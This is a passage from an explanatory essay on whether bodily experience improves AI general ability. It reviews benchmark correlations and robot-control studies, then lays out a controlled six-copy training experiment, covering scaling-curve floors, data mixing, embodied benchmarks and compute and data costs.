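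A toy calculation shows how the contingent case could produce the correlation. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its release date plus luck, and the luck on one test is independent of the luck on the other. If the release dates have a variance of 4 and the luck on each test has a variance of 1, the two scores correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Among models released on the same day, the scores don't correlate.

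Zhu checked for this by removing the part of each score that release date predicts. In a closely related analysis, the leading factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. By the best estimate, most of the leading factor remains after the adjustment. But even the remaining part could be contingent, because a company with more money can improve everything at once.

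Krakauer found that the leading component on four benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length. The later group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Zhu used far more models and different tests and found that a single factor was still dominant in July 2026.

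Epoch AI did find a small second dimension. Models that score high on it are good at software-agent tasks and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4, hence the nickname "Claudiness". Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because the pattern matches what Anthropic chose to work on.

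A more basic limitation of the correlations, for the dispute about bodies, is that the benchmarks mostly test work on a computer. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. Tests with no physical tasks can show that different symbolic skills are correlated, but not whether bodily skill is correlated with them.

### Physical skill and general ability

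The clearest sign that a model can have better general ability without being better at robot control comes from *VLM4VLA* (2026), which compared robot controllers built from different vision-language models. Starting from a vision-language model was consistently better than training from scratch, but the model's general ability poorly predicted the robot's performance. An older model, Kosmos, beat the more capable Qwen2.5-VL in some environments. Extra training on questions about physical tasks didn't improve control either. The main bottleneck was the vision encoder, so the two skills may differ partly in the visual information they need.

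The correlation could be weak for less interesting reasons. When all the models have trained on the same robot demonstrations, much of their skill comes from those demonstrations, which hides differences between the models. A correlation also shrinks when the models being compared are close in ability, just as height predicts little about which professional basketball players are best, since most of them are tall.

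Among models without special robot training, physical and general ability have risen together. In the tests by Berman and colleagues, the composite robot score more than tripled between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview, though unevenly across interfaces, and GPT-6 Astra did far better on RoboDojo than GPT-5.5 through the same interface. But newer models are better at nearly everything, so release dates confound this evidence, as they do the benchmark correlations. Rising together also doesn't mean the two abilities are at a similar level. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its latest models still had trouble getting a robot dog to move a beach ball precisely, and a month later OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture.

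If intelligence had separate peaks, improving one skill would weaken another, and small models show this. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) tested vision-language-action models on instructions with changed wording, such as different verbs or negation. All of them did worse, although they were built on models that are popular for their handling of language and images. In a larger system, this trade-off may disappear. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google reports that a version of Gemini became its best model for reasoning about physical scenes while staying strong on tests of general knowledge and programming. That model answers questions about space and objects but leaves movement to another network, so the result shows that a model can gain physical reasoning without losing other reasoning, but not that it can gain motor skill as easily.

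Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who helped propose the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, expects the remaining gap to narrow. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) writes that the usual objections to letting language models control robots (slowness, poor spatial sense and weak causal understanding) are "starting to melt away" with newer models, but that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than those with dedicated systems.

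If physical skill is only lagging, robot scores should keep rising with general scores until they match the scores of dedicated systems, even in models trained without robot data. If the language route ends on a lower peak, robot scores should level off while general scores keep rising. Robot scores had not levelled off through September 2026, but undisclosed robot data in training would also keep them rising.

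## Designing an experiment that could decide the question

Researchers who want to settle the dispute have to train models themselves, so that they know what each one learned from. Watching commercial models improve won't settle it, because companies don't disclose how much robot data went into them. Researchers also have to make most of the important decisions before training starts.

### Before training

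The researchers first choose which claim to test. The task claim is true by definition and needs no experiment. The control claim is fairly cheap to test, because they can connect the finished models to a robot. Most of the money goes to testing the learning and cost claims.

They then list the non-physical abilities they will measure. A simple rule is to include only what a person could do over the telephone. A caller can judge whether a described load will tip over, suggest which of several household objects could reach a key under a sofa, or work out from an engineer's report why a shelf collapsed. A caller can also investigate an unfamiliar machine by asking someone else to press its buttons. The list should include an ability that nobody expects a body to improve, such as algebra. If bodily data raised algebra scores as much as scores on judging loads, the gains would probably come from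 extra training in general.

People need to answer the same questions as the models, to establish a human error rate. The question writers should start after the researchers have collected the training data, and shouldn't know which model will answer. It's better to test each ability with several kinds of question because, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out, researchers have no good theory of which tests identify a real ability in a machine.

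Both sides should then agree in writing what each result would mean.

| Result on the written questions | Whom it counts against |
|---|---|
| Models with no bodily experience reach the human error rate on every listed ability | Defenders of the learning claim |
| Their error levels off above the human rate, while bodily experience takes it lower | People who think a body is unnecessary |
| Models with and without bodily experience reach the human rate, but bodily experience cuts the cost at least tenfold | People who think robots are a poor way to improve general ability |
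| Models with and without bodily experience reach the human rate at about the same cost | Defenders of the cost claim |
| All the models level off at the same error | Neither side, since something else must be missing |

Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, so they would have to accept the first row as a refutation. The second would count against Ma and Narayanan, who think grounding is enough. The third would do little to weaken their view, since they already concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition.

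The last decision is how to match budgets, which depends on the claim being tested. To test the learning claim, the models should train on equal amounts of data, because the question is what the data contain. To test the cost claim, they should cost the same in total. If an hour of robot data costs $50, including the operator and repairs, and an hour of web video costs 5 cents to download and process, then $100,000 buys 2,000 hours of robot data or 2 million hours of video. A robot-trained model might beat a model trained on 2,000 hours of video but lose to one trained on 2 million.

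### Six copies of one model

The main experiment trains six copies of one network design and gives each copy the same text.

| Copy | What it gets besides text | Who chooses the actions in its data |
|---|---|---|
| Text copy | Nothing | Nobody |
| Picture copy | Captioned images | The photographers |
| Video copy | Images and video | The people in the video and behind the camera |
| Recordings copy | Images, video, and the sensor readings and motor commands of another agent's body | The other agent |
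| Simulator copy | Images, video, and practice with a simulated body | The copy itself |
| Robot copy | Images, video, and practice with a real robot | The copy itself |

Each comparison between two copies isolates one factor, provided that nothing else differs.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Picture copy and text copy | What things look like |
| Video copy and picture copy | How things move and change |
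| Recordings copy and video copy | Forces, touch and motor commands |
| Simulator copy and recordings copy | Choosing one's own actions |
| Robot copy and simulator copy | Real physics instead of a simulator's approximation |

To keep everything else equal, the video copy must train on the same footage as the recordings copy. The recordings should also come from the simulator copy's practice, so that those two copies train on the same experience and differ only in whether their own actions produced it. Comparing the robot copy with a passive learner requires a second recordings copy trained on the robot's data.

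The recordings copy matters because defenders of embodiment often fail to separate the claim that a learner needs bodily data from the claim that it needs to choose actions and see what happens. If the recordings copy does as well as the simulator copy, and both beat the video copy, then the data matter rather than the choosing, and they could come from someone else's body. If only the simulator copy improves, then choosing actions matters.

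In that case, the researchers would also want a seventh copy that practises by writing and running programs. If it does as well as the simulator copy on the written questions, interaction was enough without the simulated body.

#### What happens to a passive twin

The recordings copy is in the position of Held and Hein's riding kitten. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tried the same arrangement with networks in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training pairs of them on 57 Atari video games. One network played, and its partner learned from exactly the same batches of the first one's experience, in the same order. The passive network usually became a much worse player. In another test, the passive network started with a copy of a good player's weights and learned only from that player's games, yet its skill soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.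 More training on the same data made it worse.

The Atari result is evidence about the control claim, but it doesn't show that a passive learner understands less. A good player rarely makes bad moves, so its games contain few examples of where those moves lead, and the passive network had to guess. When it overestimated a bad move, it made that move and got into situations it had seldom seen. In a written exam, a wrong answer to one question doesn't change the next, so the recordings copy could fail at steering a body and still do well on the written questions.

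Ostrovski and colleagues also found that the gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the network's data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. The experiment could therefore include copies that choose a fifth or half of their own actions. If choosing actions improves the written answers, these copies should benefit too, and the benefit should probably grow with the share of actions they choose.

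### Telling a floor from a slow curve

The learning claim implies that the error of copies without bodily experience has a floor above the human rate. Suppose the video copy's error on the written questions follows this formula:

error = 0.4 × *N*^(−0.5) + 0.1

Here *N* is the amount of training data, in multiples of the amount used in the smallest run, and 0.1 is the floor. The researchers don't know the formula, but they see errors of 0.50, 0.23 and 0.14 when *N* is 1, 10 and 100. A curve with no floor, 0.5 × *N*^(−0.276), goes through the first and last points.

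| *N* | Error with a floor | Error with no floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.226 | 0.265 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.113 | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.104 | 0.039 | 0.065 |

Up to *N* = 100, only the middle measurement can distinguish the curves. With no floor, the middle error should be the square root of the product of the outer two, √(0.50 × 0.14) = 0.265. With 400 questions, the difference of 0.038 has a standard error of 0.027, including the uncertainty in all three error rates, so chance could easily produce it. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.012, small enough for the same difference to make a floor likely.

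Estimating how high the floor is takes more. If the three errors are *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, and each run has ten times the data of the one before, the floor is

(*y*₁*y*₃ − *y*₂²) / (*y*₁ + *y*₃ − 2*y*₂)

With the exact values this gives 0.1. With 2,000 questions per measurement, the standard error is about 0.02, so the researchers couldn't rule out a floor of 0.06, which might be close to the human rate. That standard error includes only the random variation in which questions are on the test. Results will also differ between training runs with different random starting weights, so the researchers need to repeat each run.

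Widening the range of data helps distinguish the two curves more than adding questions does. At *N* = 10,000 the curves are far enough apart for 400 questions to distinguish them. Stopping early could even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the video copy follows the curve with the floor and the recordings copy follows the other one. At *N* = 10 the recordings copy is worse, and at *N* = 100 the two perform equally well. A team that stopped there would report that bodily data don't help, although at *N* = 10,000 those data would cut the error by more than half.

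Real learning curves are just as ambiguous. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, made up a set of training results and found two curves that fitted it within 1% of the best possible fit. When extended to 300 times the largest run, the curves differed 74.6-fold in the computing needed to reach the same error. In each of four published sets of real training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure picks differed 14- to 146-fold in the computing they predicted.

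The floor is usually the weak point. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for six models in the Pythia family, leaving the floor out of the formula changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) describes the floor as fundamentally difficult to estimate and suggests that errors in it may explain why some forecasts fail beyond 20 times the range of the data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimated the floor repeatedly from separate samples of 128 training runs, and the results varied wildly. They conclude that such estimates aren't reliable until the curve has visibly started to flatten.

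So the researchers shouldn't compare copies by their estimated floors. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends leaving some run sizes out of the fit and repeating runs with different random seeds, to check whether the fitted curve predicts the results left out. Here, the team would fit both curves to results up to *N* = 100, publish their forecasts for *N* = 1,000, and only then train the larger models. The forecasts in the table are 0.113 and 0.074, which are easy to tell apart with 2,000 questions.

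The researchers have to score the listed abilities directly. Every training run measures how well a model predicts text, but that measure is a sound way to compare the copies only if they have the same training data. This experiment depends on changing the data, which Lourie and colleagues warn breaks the link between prediction error and ability. Scores on the abilities often improve less smoothly than prediction error, so the researchers should try out many questions on separate models and drop the kinds whose scores jump about, before they know which copy does better on them.

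### How the experiment could go wrong

The most obvious danger is contaminated text, meaning text that contains the test questions or logs of robot sensor readings. Descriptions of how things feel or fall don't count as contamination, because the text copy is meant to learn from other people's words. A model that has seen the questions will do much better on the originals than on versions with changed objects and numbers. Sensor logs are harder to detect from the scores, so the team has to search the text for them before training.

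Tools that already contain skill, such as a ready-made grasping program, are mainly a problem for tests of the control claim. Testers can detect the problem by checking whether the score collapses without the tool, or whether a much weaker model does nearly as well with it. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 410 simulated robot tasks, defines four levels of help that allow such comparisons. At the first level, the model gets camera images and readings from the robot's own body and has to write all its own code. The second adds tools for perception and planning, the third adds trained models that propose grasps, and the fourth lets the model read facts such as exact object positions directly from the simulator.

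Other tests require a body by design, such as the long live robot demonstration that Tan and Jaiswal think would convince researchers. A system without a robot can't pass such a test, however well it reasons. Under the telephone rule, these tests can't be evidence for the learning claim, because a knowledgeable person on the phone couldn't possibly pass them either.

Changing the success criteria after the experiment can favour either side. A defender of the learning claim might add abilities to the list, and an opponent might decide that a 10% error rate is close enough to the human 5%. Anyone can check for such changes by comparing the published analysis with a dated copy of the plan. Results can also mislead if the model isn't told the criteria. Chen and colleagues audited GPT-6 Astra's failures and found that in 574 of 645 cases the instructions had left out a rule or numerical limit,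 such as how hard two parts could touch. They kept the scores but cautioned against treating the failures as a measure of the model's reasoning or control.

The hardest problem to handle is a null result caused by too little bodily data. The results of Kareer and colleagues suggest that an experiment might stop too soon. The simulator copy's skill with its own body is a useful check. If it still can't stack two boxes, it hasn't had enough practice for its written answers to count as evidence either way. Once it handles objects well, lack of data becomes a less likely explanation for a null result.

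#### Mixing data in the wrong proportions

A null result can also come from bad mixing. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, analyse a learner that has some data of exactly the kind the test is about and a lot of data from a different source. In their simplest example, the learner estimates *d* unknown numbers from noisy measurements. It has *n* direct measurements and *m* from the other source, whose true values are off by a total squared distance *R*. If it pools them all equally, its expected error is

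(*m*/(*n* + *m*))² × *R* + *d*/(*n* + *m*)

Extra data shrinks the second term, but the total error approaches a floor of *R* as *m* grows. For example, with *d* = 10, *n* = 200, *m* = 1,800 and *R* = 0.1, the direct measurements alone give an error of 0.050. Pooling all the data raises it to 0.086, while the best weighting of the two sources lowers it to 0.034.

In the embodiment experiment, text corresponds to the direct measurements because the test is in writing, and robot recordings are the other source. If a team mixed them in only one arbitrary proportion, it could conclude that bodily data hurt performance when the right proportion would have helped. Each copy therefore needs several runs with different shares of the extra data, perhaps 1, 3, 10 and 30%, and a separate set of questions for choosing among them.

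Jain and colleagues also found that, with the best weighting, data from the other source can reduce the error even if it is unrelated to the test. So a small gain from bodily data isn't yet evidence that bodies matter. The video copy needs the same amount of extra data and tuning, and so does a copy trained on something irrelevant, such as weather records.

### Tests that others have proposed

The best-known proposal is the embodied Turing test, which Zador, Escola and colleagues presented as a grand challenge in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. For example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. They suggest working up through worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates,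 because biologists already have detailed recordings of how these animals move.

A system without a body can't take this test, so it can't directly settle the learning claim. It is a demanding test of the control claim, although imitating an animal exactly may require copying habits that have little to do with competence. Zador and colleagues also make a prediction relevant to the cost claim. They think that matching animals' perception and movement is most of the work of building general AI, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence is considerably smaller. If so, a network that can already pass for a mouse should need much less text than an untrained network to reach a given score on the written questions. Researchers could test this without first building a convincing artificial primate.

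*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests general ability with things young children do, such as counting objects, doing jigsaws and laying the table. Each of the 17 models tested controlled a virtual person in a simulated home. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 24.53 out of 100, and GPT-5 averaged 21.54. Gemini's scores varied widely by task, with 68 on choosing gifts and 3 on working out what buttons do.

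The models didn't have to recognise objects or move limbs, because each set of pictures came with a list of every object's name, colour, position and type, and the models acted through commands such as one for walking to an object and picking it up. Poor scores therefore point to planning, spatial reasoning or trouble with the commands, and the results concern the control claim at its easiest level. The results also date from 2025, so they aren't a sound basis for judging current models.

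In *Embodied Playground*, GPT-6 Astra completed 13.8% of tasks on the first attempt, even though it could read information directly from the simulator. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 29.2%, but its published success counts don't match its percentages for every group of tasks. The tasks include the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs in a legal order. GPT-6 Astra solved half of the cases that varied the length of the plan, mostly with a simple gripper, and 9% of those that used a many-fingered hand. Chen and colleagues caution that the groups aren't controlled comparisons. Still, the puzzle suggests a good design, since researchers can also ask for the moves in writing. This lets them distinguish a reasoning problem, where the written moves are wrong, from a control problem, where the model writes the right moves but drops the rings.

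*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* similarly sorts benchmarks by why a task is hard instead of by which movement it uses. Reaching for a cup takes much the same movement as reaching for a stick to get a ball from under a car, but only the second requires working out that a stick would help. Researchers could test that reasoning in writing, without the reaching. PhysToolBench (2026), described in *ChronoPhyBench*, comes close to this by testing whether models can recognise tools, analyse what they do and find creative uses for them.

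| Proposal | Claim it can test |
|---|---|
| Embodied Turing test | The control claim |
| Long live demonstration with a robot | The control claim, mixed up with the task claim |
| Household tasks from early childhood | The control claim, with most of the seeing and moving supplied |
| *Embodied Playground* | The control claim |
| PhysToolBench | The learning or cost claim, if models with different training take it |

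None of these benchmarks can by itself test the learning claim or the cost claim, because each one scores a finished model. The same is true of the 160 benchmarks for robots, embodied agents and world models surveyed in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026). To test either claim, researchers have to give the same test to models whose training differed in a known way. *Embodied-R1.5* makes only part of this comparison.

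### What a small laboratory could run now

Training computation grows faster than model size because larger models also need more data. By a common rule, a model should train on about 20 tokens per weight, and training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model ten times as large needs a hundred times as much computation. The table's figures are for a graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, with bodily data making up a tenth of the tokens and each hour of robot recordings yielding 100,000 tokens. These assumptions are rough, and the last could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

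| Weights in the model | *N* | GPU-hours for one run | Hours of bodily data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1 | Less than 1 | 80 |
| 134 million | About 33 | 2 | 2,700 |
| 1 billion | 250 | 110 | 20,000 |
| 40 billion | 10,000 | 180,000 | 800,000 |

A university group could afford the experiment at sizes up to a billion weights. Seven copies with three repeats each would take about 2,300 GPU-hours at that size, or some $6,000 at $2.50 an hour. Tuning would cost more. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't estimate a learning curve, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Trying 256 combinations for each of the seven copies at 134 million weights would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

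The group would run short of bodily data before computing power. A billion-weight model would use about 20,000 hours of data, roughly the total in all public robot recordings. The group could train the recordings copy on those, and the simulator copy could generate its own practice. The robot copy would be out of reach, since even seven robots working ten hours a day would take a year to gather the data for one run, and each repeat would take another year.

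Such a study could detect a large effect, but a null result would be weak evidence of no effect. At *N* = 250, the two curves in the earlier example predict errors of 0.125 and 0.109, which we could barely distinguish with 2,000 questions. Models this small can answer simple school science questions but can't work out why a shelf collapsed, so the study could cover only the easiest abilities on the list.

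The group could study harder questions more cheaply by starting from an open-weight model with several billion weights and running the comparison suggested earlier, further training on first-person video with and without the hand movements. The starting model has already been trained on an enormous amount of data, possibly including robot data, so the comparison can't test whether bodily experience is necessary, only whether the next hour of training is better spent on bodily data. That is a small version of the cost claim. To test the control claim as well, the group could use *Inspect Robots* (2026), standalone, reusable software for evaluating general-purpose agents on physical robots.

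The full experiment needs the budget of a large company or a government. At 40 billion weights, seven copies with three repeats each would take nearly 4 million GPU-hours, or about $10 million at the same price, which several AI companies could easily pay. The bodily data would be harder to get, because 800,000 hours is forty times the public total. Each run of a robot copy would need about 270 robots working for a year. Fellous and colleagues think research on embodiment has outgrown single laboratories and point to the CERN particle physics laboratory and the Webb space telescope as models. Zador and colleagues want a shared computing platform for the same reason. Without the robot copy, researchers could still run the rest of the experiment with simulated bodies, and the result would bear directly on the hypothesis of Fellous and colleagues, which covers simulated bodies.
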